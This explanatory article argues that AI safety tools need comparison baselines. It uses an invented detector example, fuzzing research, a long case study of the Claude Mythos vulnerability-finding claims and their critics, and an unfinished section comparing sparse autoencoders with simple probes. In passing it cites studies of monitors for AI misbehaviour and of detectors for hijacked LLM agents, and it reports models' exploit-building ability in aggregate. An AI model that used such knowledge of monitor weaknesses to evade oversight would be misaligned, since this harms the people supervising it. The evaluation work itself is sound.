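# Why comparison benchmarks matter when evaluating claimed AI safety verification tools

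## What a comparison adds to a claim about a safety tool

A safety verification tool is any method that someone offers as evidence that an artificial intelligence (AI) system, or something the system has produced, is safe. A formal verifier tries to prove mathematically that a neural network stays within stated limits. A detector scans a model's conversations or internal activity and flags what looks harmful. An auditing method searches a model for hidden flaws, and a vulnerability scanner searches program code for security holes. A safety score condenses a model's answers to a set of test questions into one number. Only the formal verifier offers a proof, while the other tools usually come with a statistical result showing how often the tool was right on a particular set of cases.

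A detection rate is hard to interpret on its own. If a detector catches 95% of harmful conversations, anyone deciding whether to install it still needs to know how many of the same conversations a cheaper detector, or the one already running, would have caught.

### The parts of a claim

A claim about a safety tool has four parts: the property it checks, the cases it was tested on, the score it reached, and the alternative it supposedly improves on. Research on fuzzers, programs that feed random inputs to software until something crashes, describes these parts in the most detail. In *Evaluating Fuzz Testing* (2018), Klees, Ruef and colleagues ask anyone with a new fuzzer to choose a baseline fuzzer, a sample of target programs, a performance measure, and a set of configuration parameters, such as the starting files and the running time. They examined 32 papers and found none that handled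 every step properly.

The settings used in a comparison can decide its outcome. When Klees and colleagues started the fuzzer AFLFast from an empty file, it found more than 1,000 crashing inputs in one program. When they started from a small non-empty file, AFLFast found 24 and the older fuzzer AFL found 23.

A comparison between safety tools also needs an argument that the test measures the right property. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026), an audit of a widely used set of harmful requests, treats a score as support for a claim about a model only where there is a warrant, meaning a reason to believe that the score measures the attribute in question. It gives the example of HELM Safety, an average of five benchmarks that readers commonly and generously take as a measurement of a model's safety. A comparison can't supply a missing warrant, because testing two tools for the wrong property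 only ranks them on that property, however precise the ranking is.

Some claims about a safety tool can be checked without comparing it to an alternative. If a scanner reports a real security hole, the finding is correct regardless of what other scanners would find, and a valid proof holds even if another verifier could have produced it faster. But a claim that a tool is "better", "new" or "worth the cost" requires a comparison, and a decision to adopt a tool nearly always depends on such a claim.

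### Two meanings of "benchmark"

People use "comparison benchmark" to mean two things. One is a shared test, with a fixed set of cases and a scoring rule, on which several tools can run. *How should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) uses the word in this sense in its review of 210 safety benchmarks. The other is the reference score on the test, as when a fund manager's "benchmark" is the return of the stock index. This section uses "benchmark" for the test and "baseline" for the reference method whose score on that test a new tool has to beat.

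*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from NAAIMES, an international network of government bodies that work on AI measurement, explains that without a baseline, nobody can tell whether a score of 10% is strong or poor. The terminology is not yet settled, and the guide uses "evaluation" for what others call a benchmark.

Researchers in a field can compare their tools with baselines without sharing a standard benchmark. In *SoK*, Schloegel, Bars and colleagues (2024) reviewed 150 fuzzing papers from 2018 to 2023. The average paper compared its tool with 3.2 others, but 61% of the papers used no standard benchmark. Researchers chose their own target programs, and 76% of the 753 different programs appeared in only one paper. Readers can therefore rarely compare results across papers.

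### A worked example

In this invented example, a company has 10,000 transcripts of conversations between users and a language model. Human readers have read them all and found 100 harmful and 9,900 harmless. Their verdicts are the ground truth, the correct answer for each case, which must come from a source other than the tools being tested. For many safety properties, such answers are missing or doubtful. The base rate, the share of transcripts that are harmful, is 1%.

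The company already runs a filter, and a vendor offers a new tool. The last column of the table shows a trivial tool that always answers "safe".

| | New tool | Filter in use | Always "safe" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful transcripts found, of 100 | 95 | 80 | 0 |
| Harmless transcripts flagged, of 9,900 | 495 | 99 | 0 |
| Alarms in total | 590 | 179 | 0 |
| Recall | 95% | 80% | 0% |
| False-positive rate | 5% | 1% | 0% |
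| Precision | 16% | 45% | none |
| Accuracy | 95% | 98.8% | 99% |

Recall is the share of real problems that a tool finds. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it wrongly flags. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (2026), a test of monitors for AI misbehaviour, instead reports a miss rate, which is one minus recall, beside a false alarm rate. Precision is the share of alarms that are real problems. The new tool raised 590 alarms with a precision of 16%, so a reviewer would find harm in about one in every six.

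The new tool has better recall than the filter. It finds 15 more harmful transcripts but raises 396 more false alarms, or about 26 for each extra find. That trade is worth making if a miss could lead to a death and a review takes a minute, but probably not if every alarm cuts off a paying customer mid-conversation. The company can't make this judgement from the vendor's 95% alone, because it needs the filter's figures to see how many false alarms the new tool adds. Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are correct, is misleading here because it ranks the new tool, at 95%, below a tool that never raises an alarm, which would score 99%.

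The low precision comes mostly from the base rate. With base rate π, recall R and false-positive rate F,

precision = πR / (πR + (1 − π)F).

For the new tool this gives 0.0095 / (0.0095 + 0.0495), or 16%. *PreAct-Bench* (2026) applies the same formula to monitors of language models. If the vendor had tested the same two tools on 5,000 harmful and 5,000 harmless transcripts, their recall and false-positive rates would stay the same, but the new tool's precision would rise to 95%. Its accuracy would still be 95%, but would now be higher than the filter's 89.5%.

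Real detectors show the same effect. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) compared an ensemble of detectors for AI-generated images with a single detector. When 1% of images are synthetic, the ensemble's precision is 0.13 and the single detector's is 0.57, because the ensemble's false-positive rate is 9.4 times as high. Safety benchmarks rarely correct for how common dangerous cases are. Yu and colleagues calculate that, with this correction, systems with similar benchmark scores can differ by an order of magnitude in their implied risk in use.

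Researchers also often summarise a detector by its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). Most detectors give each case a suspicion score and raise an alarm above some threshold. The AUROC is the chance that a detector scores a random harmful case above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. It doesn't depend on the threshold or the base rate, which makes it useful for ranking detectors but a poor guide to daily use. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) examined detectors meant to identify AI agents under an attacker's control. One had an AUROC of 0.879, but with attacks in 2% of runs and a threshold meant to catch 80% of them, it raised 12.2 false alerts for every true one. Several of the detectors also flagged harmless runs more often when those runs resembled attacks, so a precision figure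 means little without a description of the harmless cases behind it.

The invented comparison also doesn't show which detector is better, because the new tool's 95% and the filter's 80% were measured at different false-positive rates. To find out, the company would have to raise the new tool's threshold until it also flags 1% of harmless transcripts, then recount the harmful ones it finds. If it finds 88, it is better than the filter, but if it finds only 78, its higher score came from a looser threshold. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) similarly reports recall under a fixed limit on false positives, because misuse is rare in the world but common in any benchmark that studies it.

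### Kinds of baseline

The filter and the constant answer are two baselines among several, and each kind answers a different question.

Comparing a tool with chance, or with a constant answer, shows whether it has picked up any signal at all. Even this basic check can be missing from published work. DeMasi, Kording and Recht (2017), in *Meaningless comparisons lead to false optimism in medical machine learning*, reviewed algorithms that monitor mental wellbeing, for instance from phone data, and found that about 77% of the literature ignored the patient's own baseline state. If someone's mood hardly changes, always predicting their usual mood will be accurate without any phone data.

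Comparing a safety tool with a simple rule can show whether the test was hard enough to justify a complicated tool. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (Arp, Quiring and colleagues, 2020) compares a published intrusion detector, Kitsune, with a rule that counts network packets in a ten-second window and raises an alarm when the count leaves its normal range. Kitsune computes 115 features for each packet and passes them through 12 neural networks and then a final one. On a recording of Mirai, malware that takes over internet-connected devices, the rule caught 99.6% of malicious packets at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, and Kitsune caught 88.2%. The attack in the recording was so conspicuous that the data could not justify a complicated detector. Arp and colleagues do not conclude that counting packets would stop Mirai in the wild, or that Kitsune is useless against other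 attacks.

A strong simple method is a harder baseline to beat, and comparing a tool with one shows whether the tool's added complexity improves its results. The same researchers compared VulDeePecker, a neural network that looks for vulnerabilities in source code, with a linear classifier that uses only short sequences of code tokens. At a false-positive rate of 2.9%, the linear classifier found 96.3% of the vulnerable snippets and the network found 81.8%, although the network was 18 times larger. Their AUROCs were 0.986 and 0.984, so comparing those alone would have shown almost no difference. Similarly, in the study of hijacked agents, only a detector built on TF-IDF, an old technique that weights words by how rare they are, kept its precision above one half at a 2% attack rate.

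The most useful baseline for a buyer is the tool they already use, because the comparison shows what would change if they switched. Researchers should also include the best existing rival, but they don't always do so. Schloegel and colleagues found that 20% of the fuzzing papers left out at least one relevant state-of-the-art tool, and 3% left out the tool that their own was built on.

Human experts can serve as the baseline for a job that people do now or could do. They cost more than a software baseline, and NAAIMES expects human baselines to be statistically robust, so a handful of volunteers is not enough. That may explain why human baselines are scarce. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of language-model benchmarks, recorded a human baseline for 146 papers and none for 305.

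A tool can also serve as its own baseline. In an ablation, researchers remove one component and rerun the test to see whether that component produced the gain. *ConsisGuard* (2026), which presents a filter for harmful requests and answers, examines whether its improvement comes from the new training idea or merely from the additional synthetic data. *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (2026) tested a gate that screens incoming requests, with and without a further layer that reviews selected answers. When both versions refused harmless requests equally often, the extra layer brought a small benefit on one dataset and no consistent benefit on a held-out set.

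All of these baselines are relative, so two scanners that each find five bugs look equally good even if the program contains two hundred. A reference with known bugs shows how many there were to find. *Magma* (2020) is a fuzzing benchmark built to provide that count, which earlier test sets mostly could not. Knowing the actual bugs can also overturn a ranking. Klees and colleagues traced 57,142 crashing inputs that a standard heuristic had counted as "unique" and found that nine patches fixed them all. Schloegel and colleagues repeated part of the evaluation of a fuzzer called MemLock and found that it produced far more "unique" crashes than AFL but found only three bugs to AFL's four.

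### What can go wrong without a baseline

A high score with nothing beside it may have several causes other than a better tool.

- The test may be easy. The gate in *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* gave much higher harmfulness scores to the requests in one popular test set, AdvBench, than to the unsafe requests in another, XSTest. A threshold that looks excellent on AdvBench may protect less well elsewhere.
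- The underlying model may be stronger. A detector built on this year's language model can beat last year's detector because the model improved, while the detection method added nothing. Running the old method on the new model separates the two, provided that everyone knows which models were involved. *Chasing Shadows* (2025), a review of security research with language models, lists ambiguity about the model among the problems it found in over 20% of papers.
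- The developers may have worked harder on their own tool. *A Plea for Neutral Comparison Studies in Computational Sciences* (2012) observes that authors spend most of their energy on the new method, and hunt for the programming error when that method fails. A poor baseline hides the effort as well as a missing one does. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes a field, the learning of similarity measures, in which published scores rose year after year until equally careful tuning brought the original method almost level with its successors.
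- The tool may flag more of everything. In the invented example the new tool's extra recall came with five times the filter's false-positive rate, and a report that gave only the 95% would have hidden it.

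## Claude Mythos as a vulnerability finder: a claim published without a comparison with existing tools

On 7 April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose language model that it described as strikingly good at finding security flaws in software. Anthropic did not release the model to the general public. It gave access to a limited group of companies and open-source developers, through a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could use the model as a vulnerability scanner and repair their own code first.

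### What Anthropic claimed

In their technical account, *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) wrote that Mythos could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser, and that it had already found thousands of high- and critical-severity ones. The flaws it found included a 27-year-old one in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and a 16-year-old one in FFmpeg, a video-processing library that researchers have fuzzed heavily.

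The researchers put a program and its source code in an isolated container and asked Mythos to find a vulnerability. To avoid collecting the same flaw hundreds of times, they assigned each copy of the model a different file, starting with the files Mythos had ranked as most promising. Each copy could read the code, run the program to test a suspicion, and write a report. Another copy then judged whether the report was real and important. The team ran this process about a thousand times on OpenBSD for under $20,000.

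Outside contractors manually reviewed 198 of the reports. They agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of cases and came within one level of it in 98%. Carlini and colleagues reasoned that, if these rates held for the rest, Mythos had found over a thousand more critical flaws and thousands more high-severity ones. But these rates measure agreement on severity and don't show how many reports were false alarms. The team made a narrower claim about false alarms, that it had yet to see one in FFmpeg because a separate program, AddressSanitizer, automatically confirms flaws that corrupt memory. Many other security flaws, such as missing permission checks, have no such automatic test.

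In one of their two comparisons, Carlini and colleagues tested how often Mythos and an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, could build working attacks from flaws in the Firefox browser. Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, and Mythos succeeded 181 times when the team repeated the experiment. Opus 4.6 had already found those flaws, so the experiment measures skill at exploiting flaws, not at finding them.

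The other comparison comes closer to measuring how well the models find vulnerabilities. The team ran its models on roughly 7,000 entry points in about a thousand open-source projects covered by OSS-Fuzz, a large fuzzing project, and graded the worst crash each model could cause on a five-level scale. Opus 4.6 and the smaller Sonnet 4.6 each reached the two lowest levels about 250 to 275 times, while Mythos reached them 595 times. Mythos also reached the top level, complete control of the program, on ten targets. Neither older model got past the third level.

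Both baselines are Anthropic's own models. The team drew the 7,000 entry points from a fuzzing project, but it reported no scores on them for a fuzzer, a conventional code analyser or another company's model.

### What the critics asked for

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, criticized Anthropic's announcement for providing no comparison with existing automated security tools and no false-positive rates. In comments that the AI Now Institute reposted, she added that withholding the model even from independent evaluators made it harder for experts to check the claims.

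The age of the flaws allows a rough comparison with existing tools. Carlini and colleagues wrote that every fuzzer and every human reviewer had missed the FFmpeg flaw. That is good evidence that Mythos can find flaws that fuzzers miss. It doesn't show which tool is better, because nobody counted the flaws that a fuzzer would find and Mythos would miss, or checked what the fuzzers would have found with another $10,000 of computing time, roughly what Anthropic spent on FFmpeg.

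The security writer Bruce Schneier and his co-author David Lie called the announcement a "highlight reel" in *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (2026). They wanted to know how often Mythos had flagged sound code, because if a model raises thousands of false alarms, skilled people still have to sort through them. They also suspected that it would do worse on software unlike its training data, such as medical device firmware and industrial control systems. They said Anthropic had acted responsibly by holding the model back.

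Anthropic had a good reason to withhold details of the unpatched flaws, which were over 99% of the total in April, because describing them would have helped attackers. Researchers usually give a program's maintainers about 90 days before publishing a flaw. In the meantime, Anthropic published cryptographic fingerprints of some of the findings it withheld, so that readers can later confirm it had them in April. But the disclosure rules don't cover aggregate figures such as a count of false alarms, which would not have helped attackers. Schneier and Lie asked for figures of this kind, and Anthropic published some in May.

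### Small models and the supplied function

The first outside comparison came within two days. For *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort extracted the relevant code for flaws that Anthropic had showcased and gave it to small, cheap models, most of them free to download. Fort is founder and chief scientist of AISLE, which builds its own AI system for finding and repairing vulnerabilities, so he had a commercial interest in showing that Mythos was replaceable. He argues openly that the value lies in the system around a model.

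Mythos had also found a 17-year-old flaw in FreeBSD, another operating system. For one test he isolated the function containing the flaw and gave it to eight models, along with a description of what the function did and where its input came from. He asked each for a security assessment. The models had no tools and could not run the code, but all eight found the flaw. The smallest uses 3.6 billion parameters at a time and costs $0.11 per million tokens, the word fragments by which AI companies bill usage. The OpenBSD flaw was harder to find, and one of the eight models recovered the full explanation while another described the code as robust.

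Mythos had to search an operating system for the flaw, while the small models received the one function that contained it. Fort acknowledges this in his caveats. His prompts often included hints, he tested no model with tools, and he calls the results an upper bound on what the same models would achieve in an autonomous scan. He argues that a well-designed system narrows the search by itself before it runs the model. That may be true, but his test began after the narrowing, so it didn't measure how well a cheap system would narrow the search.

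A comparison must give each vulnerability finder the same code, in the same quantity, with the same hints, tools and budget, and score the answers by the same rule. If any of these differs, that difference could explain a gap between the scores, or the lack of one. Fort's results also include no score for Mythos on the isolated function, so they show that small models can pass this test, but not whether Mythos would pass it more reliably.

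A reader named Chase Brower exposed a second weakness in the test when he gave the repaired FreeBSD function to one of the small models and it still reported a vulnerability. Fort then ran six of his models three times on each version and published the results on 9 April. The models reported a vulnerability in all 18 runs on the flawed version and in 12 of 18 on the repaired version. Three of the six, including the 3.6-billion-parameter model, flagged the repaired code every time, so on this pair of functions their answers were no more informative than a rule that calls everything vulnerable. Only GPT-OSS-120b was right in all six of its runs.

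Since few functions in a large program are flawed, a false-alarm rate of two in three would mean that a broad search produced far more false alarms than real finds. The rate on ordinary code could be far lower, because a newly repaired function is unusually hard to judge when it looks almost identical to a flawed one. Fort's data can't show whether it is, since all 18 runs used the same repaired function. He takes the result as support for his view that the surrounding system has to catch such errors.

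Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* (2026) measured how much supplying the flawed function had helped. Researchers at Semgrep, which sells code-scanning software, ran five publicly available models on the same OpenBSD and FreeBSD flaws, eight times each, first with the whole source file and then with only the flawed function. With only the function, two of the models, Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4, gave at least part of the right cause as their main finding in all 32 of their runs. With the whole file, they did so in 2 of 32. Across all five models, 3 of 80 whole-file runs succeeded. An operating system is far larger than a single file, so most of the difficulty that Fort's design removed lies in finding the flawed code.

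Semgrep's test also differed from Anthropic's. It used a plain request to find the vulnerability in the file, while Anthropic's researchers let Mythos run the program to test whether suspected bugs were real, and made about a thousand runs on OpenBSD. Eight attempts is also a small sample, since a model that succeeds nearly a third of the time will still fail all eight about 5% of the time. Semgrep didn't run Mythos either, and its finding that models do better when conventional software first picks out the interesting code favors its business, which the company partly acknowledges.

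### A code base that other tools had already cleaned

*Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026), by curl's lead developer, describes a Mythos scan of curl, a program and library for transferring data that runs on billions of devices. The developer never got direct access to the model. Someone else ran it on 178,000 lines of curl's code and sent him a report in May.

The report listed five "confirmed" security vulnerabilities. After some hours of checking, curl's security team confirmed only one, which was of low severity. Three of the others were false alarms about behaviour that curl's documentation already describes, and the last was a bug with no security consequence. The report also clearly described about twenty other bugs, with hardly any false alarms. The lead developer concluded that the excitement around Mythos had been "primarily marketing", and he saw no sign that it found more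 advanced problems than earlier AI tools had.

In the eight to ten months before Mythos scanned curl, AISLE's system, OpenAI's Codex Security and a third scanner, Zeropath, had already prompted between 200 and 300 bug fixes, including probably a dozen or more published vulnerabilities, so Mythos could find only the bugs that remained. If Mythos had gone first, it might have found many of the same bugs, and AISLE's system might then have found only one minor flaw. The lead developer makes this point and adds that curl is only one program.

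The scan is therefore more useful to a buyer considering Mythos than to a researcher comparing scanners. A project that already uses several AI scanners may get one small vulnerability and some twenty bug fixes from adding Mythos. Ranking the scanners would require running them all on the same old version of curl. Even then, a newer model's training data might include descriptions of the flaws, which is why Anthropic's researchers had switched from known flaws to unknown ones.

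The curl scan also differed from Anthropic's own set-up. According to its methodology note, the scan re-checked candidate findings by reading the source code, without the automatic crash test that had kept false alarms out of the FFmpeg results. Only one of its five alarms was a real vulnerability. The sample is tiny, but it suggests that the clean record in April was due in large part to the crash test.

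Despite his scepticism, the developer considers AI scanners in general significantly better at finding security flaws than any traditional code analyser. This is the closest anyone here comes to answering Khlaaf's question about existing tools. He is an expert who has used both kinds for years, but he is judging AI tools as a group and gives no measurements.

### Precision and recall on one kind of flaw

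Semgrep's *We benchmarked A LOT of models, here’s how they compare to Mythos*, published in August 2026, uses four code bases with 275 hand-reviewed findings, of which 144 were real flaws. All 144 are insecure direct object references, where a program hands over a record without checking that the user has a right to it. Mythos found 20 of them, a recall of 13.9%, with a precision of 80.0%. It ranked fifth for precision and fifteenth for recall among 17 configurations without a custom-built system around the model.

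| Configuration | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos, inside Claude Security | 80.0% | 13.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 76.5% | 38.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 83.3% | 29.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, high effort | 80.0% | 23.5% |
| GLM 5.2 | 82.6% | 16.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 88.9% | 6.7% |

The table does not compare the models on the same task, which weakens it as evidence against Mythos. Mythos was available only inside Claude Security, Anthropic's own scanning product, which looks for many classes of flaw at once. The other models received Semgrep's standard prompt. The system a model runs in can greatly affect its results. When Semgrep ran GPT-5.6 Sol in three different systems, its recall varied by a factor of 6.5, and one of the three results was below that of Mythos.

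Mythos was also scored differently from its rivals. A language model judged whether its findings matched the known flaws, while a fixed matching rule scored the others. A language model may accept a correct finding that a fixed rule would reject for pointing at the wrong line, so the difference could have helped Mythos. Semgrep doesn't report how much it mattered, but advises buyers to ask which matching rule produced a number, and says the choice changed its own figures enough that it reran the tests.

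Some of the gaps are also too small to support a ranking. A precision of 80.0% with 20 correct findings implies about 25 alarms, and with a sample that small, the true precision could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 61% to 91%. GLM 5.2, a model that anyone can download, found only about three more flaws than Mythos. Opus 5's lead is much harder to attribute to chance, since it found nearly three times as many.

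Semgrep has a commercial interest in one of its conclusions, that the system around a model matters more than the model, because it sells a scanning system called Semgrep Multimodal. It discloses the conflict and keeps its product out of the main tables. The result is also of limited use for assessing Anthropic's April claim, because Semgrep tested for missing permission checks, while Anthropic's examples were mainly flaws that corrupt memory. Low recall on missing permission checks is useful information for a company that writes web applications, but it is weak evidence about searching an operating system for flaws.

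### The UK government's tests

The AI Security Institute (AISI), a UK government body that tests AI models, was running the same cyber tests on successive models before Mythos existed. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports results on two kinds of test. In capture-the-flag tasks, a model must break into a small prepared system and retrieve hidden text. Mythos succeeded in 73% of attempts at the expert tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. The second kind, a cyber range, simulates a whole network. AISI's range "The Last Ones" has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human 20 hours.

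Mythos was the first model to finish the range, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, while the next best model, Opus 4.6, completed 16. AISI, which has no rival product to sell, gave both models ten attempts and a budget of 100 million tokens each. The six-step gap can't come from a hint given to one model or a difference in scoring, because the network, budget and scoring were the same for both.

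Mythos' lead over other companies' models was brief. According to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished the same range in 2 of 10 attempts a few weeks later and did better than Mythos on a set of capture-the-flag tasks. AISI's chart, reproduced by The Decoder, shows both models averaging about 22 steps.

AISI later received a newer version of Mythos Preview. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that this version succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts on "The Last Ones" and 3 of 10 on a second range that no model had finished before. GPT-5.5 succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts on the first range. Ten attempts per model are too few to establish a difference on that range, because two equally able models would show a gap at least that wide about 37% of the time by chance. Only Mythos completed the second range, which is better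 evidence of a difference.

On a separate set of shorter tasks, AISI limits every model to 2.5 million tokens. AISI says this understates what the newest models can do but keeps their scores comparable with those of older ones. Even under this limit, Mythos solved all six of the longest tasks every time, so the set can no longer measure how far ahead it is.

These tests address only part of Anthropic's claim. The networks had no active defenders, and setting off alarms carried no penalty. More important for a vulnerability finder, AISI deliberately built the weaknesses into its test systems, so success there doesn't measure how many unknown flaws a model would find in a real code base. AISI lists vulnerability discovery in real systems as future work.

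### How many findings survived human review

Anthropic answered part of the false-alarm question in May. *Project Glasswing* (2026), its update on the programme, reports that Mythos produced 23,019 candidate vulnerabilities in more than 1,000 open-source projects and rated 6,202 of them high or critical. Six independent security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic itself, checked 1,752 of the highly rated candidates. Of these, 1,587 (90.6%) were real, and 1,094 (62.4%) were both real and of high or critical severity.

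A precision of 90.6% on real software is a strong result, and it shows that Mythos did not invent most of the flaws it reported. Its severity ratings look less accurate than they did in April. Reviewers rated 493 of the 1,587 real flaws, nearly a third, as less severe than Mythos had, whereas in the earlier sample of 198 the ratings matched exactly in 89% of cases. Differences between the samples may explain this, but the later one is almost nine times as large.

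The figure also covers only some of the candidates. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* counted 21,119 that nobody outside Anthropic had reviewed. Reviewers had concentrated on findings with high ratings, so the precision of the rest could be different.

*Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) describes a later, second round at curl, where Anthropic's open-source scanner had delivered 45 reports without such review. The project had analysed 34 of them and judged that 19 were not vulnerabilities and 6 were of low severity. This doesn't contradict the 90.6%, because precision falls as real flaws become rarer, and curl had few left after a year of AI scanning. But a maintainer of well-kept software should expect results closer to curl's than to Anthropic's average.

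By November, Anthropic's claimed share of findings that were real had risen to 94.2%. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) questions how that share treats two groups among the 37,966 findings: 1,654 marked as duplicates and 419 that Anthropic had withdrawn. VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability intelligence, also emphasizes how few repairs were made, 217 by its reading of Anthropic's public ledger. Anthropic (2026) reported 629 patches for 5,087 disclosed vulnerabilities on its disclosure dashboard. Both repair counts are poor measures of the tool, since repairs depend on how much time volunteer maintainers have.

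The programme's totals kept growing. CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* reports that Glasswing partners found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July. The data came from 33 organisations, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti*. This total doesn't show what the same organisations would have found with the same effort and another model. The May update came closer to such a comparison. It reports that Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, found 271 vulnerabilities in one version of the browser with Mythos, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Opus 4.6. But the versions were different, and Anthropic doesn't report whether Mozilla searched equally hard both times.

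### Which parts of the claim held up

Anthropic's announcement made claims about two skills, finding flaws and building attacks that exploit them. The comparisons support the claim about attacks. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks, most of which test attack-building, and placed Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the earlier trend, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) gives the ability to build attacks as a primary reason for the restricted release. Fort's experiment barely tested that ability, because he had models reason about attacks but never asked them to carry one out.

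The claim that Mythos finds real flaws in important software, largely by itself, also stands. Reviewers could check it without a baseline, and they confirmed most of the reported flaws they examined.

Whether Mythos finds flaws better than other models is much less certain. Epoch AI found that serious vulnerabilities recorded by 21 notable organisations were 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Project Glasswing included up to $100 million in usage credits, and older models might have found many of the same flaws if someone had paid for an equally wide search. Epoch AI knew of no benchmark for finding vulnerabilities in source code that was still hard enough to show whether Mythos is better. It thinks Mythos's advantage in discovery is probably that it raises fewer false alarms and judges severity better, though the severity figures from May make the claim about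 severity harder to accept.

Schneier went further in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, writing that it is "just not true" that Mythos is superior at finding vulnerabilities. The evidence doesn't establish that either, because the curl scan followed months of cleanup with other tools, and Semgrep's August test covered one class of flaw with unequal scoring. The comparisons did weaken the impression that only Mythos could do this work. AISLE's system and others had been finding serious flaws in heavily checked software for months before the announcement.

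Khlaaf's first objection remains unanswered. None of these comparisons tested Mythos alongside a fuzzer or a conventional code analyser on the same programs with the same budget. No one measured its recall on memory-corruption flaws, the kind that made it famous, or published a false-positive rate for its unfiltered output. A direct test would give Mythos, an older model and a fuzzer the same budget and the same versions of the same programs, then send all their reports to reviewers who didn't know which tool had produced them.

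## Sparse autoencoders: gains that shrank when simple methods were tested beside them

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network used to look inside language models. It re-expresses a model's internal activity as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once. Interpretability researchers, who study the inner workings of neural networks, put a great deal of effort into SAEs from 2023 onwards. In early 2025, three groups compared SAEs with much simpler methods, and the simpler methods usually did better.

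### What a sparse autoencoder does

A language model processes text in layers, and each layer represents every token as a list of a few thousand numbers, called an activation. The activation holds a lot of information about the text, but each number usually responds to many unrelated concepts, so reading the numbers one by one doesn't help much. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) translates the activation into a list that people may be able to read.

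1. An encoder turns the activation x into a much longer list, z = ReLU(Ax + b). The matrix A and the constants b are learned in training, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each entry of z is a feature. Gemma Scope, the set of SAEs that Google DeepMind released for its Gemma 2 language models, includes SAEs with about 16,000 features and others with a million.
2. A decoder rebuilds the activation from the features, x̂ = Dz + c. Each column of D is a direction, and the decoder adds up these directions in proportion to the values of their features.
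3. Training adjusts A, b, D and c to make this loss as small as possible:

L = ‖x̂ − x‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the rebuilt activation and the original. The second adds up the feature values to penalize the SAE for every feature it uses, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Gemma Scope instead penalizes the number of active features. *Position* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2026) explains the reasoning. A large collection of text covers many concepts, but one sentence contains only a few. An SAE that may use only a few features at a time should therefore learn features that each stand for one concept.

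Researchers don't specify which concepts an SAE should learn. Afterwards, usually a language model labels each feature by reading the texts that activate it most and describing what they share. Anthropic's researchers found a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge this way. They set it to a high value in a chatbot, which then brought the bridge into its answers whatever the question.

This suggested several uses in safety work. A developer could monitor a feature that represents harmful intent and raise an alarm when it became active, or turn a feature up or down to steer the model. The most ambitious hope was to list every concept a model uses, including dangerous ones that nobody had thought to look for.

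These hopes were hard to test because no one knows the true list of concepts inside a language model. Researchers mostly scored SAEs on how well they rebuilt activations and how sensible the feature labels looked. An SAE can do well on both and still be useless for detecting or steering anything. The 2025 studies therefore tested SAEs on practical tasks that other methods could also do.

### The simple rivals

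Logistic regression is the standard probe, a small classifier trained on a model's activations. It needs labelled examples, such as harmful and harmless requests, and learns one weight for each number in the activation. It then estimates the probability that a new request is harmful as 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·x + b))), where x is the request's activation, w is the list of weights and b is a learned constant.

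Difference in means requires even less work. A researcher averages the activations of the harmful examples, averages those of the harmless ones, and subtracts:

w = mean(x, harmful) − mean(x, harmless)

To detect harmful text, the researcher scores each new text by w·x, which is high when the text's activation x points in the harmful direction w. To steer the model, the researcher adds a multiple of w to its activations as it generates text.

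With prompting, researchers detect a concept by asking a language model whether a text contains it, and steer a model by adding an instruction to the user's request. Neither involves reading or editing the activations.

A probe and a difference in means only work for a concept that somebody has already named and collected examples of. An SAE doesn't need those examples, but training one takes a lot of compute, and it may not learn the concept a user wants.

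### AxBench: 500 concepts

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) built AxBench because no existing benchmark compared these methods directly. They drew 500 concepts for each of four layers, two in a small Gemma 2 model and two in a larger one. The concepts came from the published labels of Gemma Scope features, so every concept had an SAE feature that supposedly matched it.

A language model then wrote the examples, 144 per concept for training and about 72 for testing detection. Each training example cost under $0.00006, so a concept's full training set cost less than a cent. The test set included difficult negative examples that used a related word in a different sense. Wu and colleagues measured detection by AUROC, where random guessing scores 0.5.

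The steering test checked whether each method could make the model include a given concept in its answers to ordinary instructions. Another language model gave each answer three scores of 0, 1 or 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, which is zero if any of them is zero, so an answer that talks about the Golden Gate Bridge but ignores the instruction scores zero.

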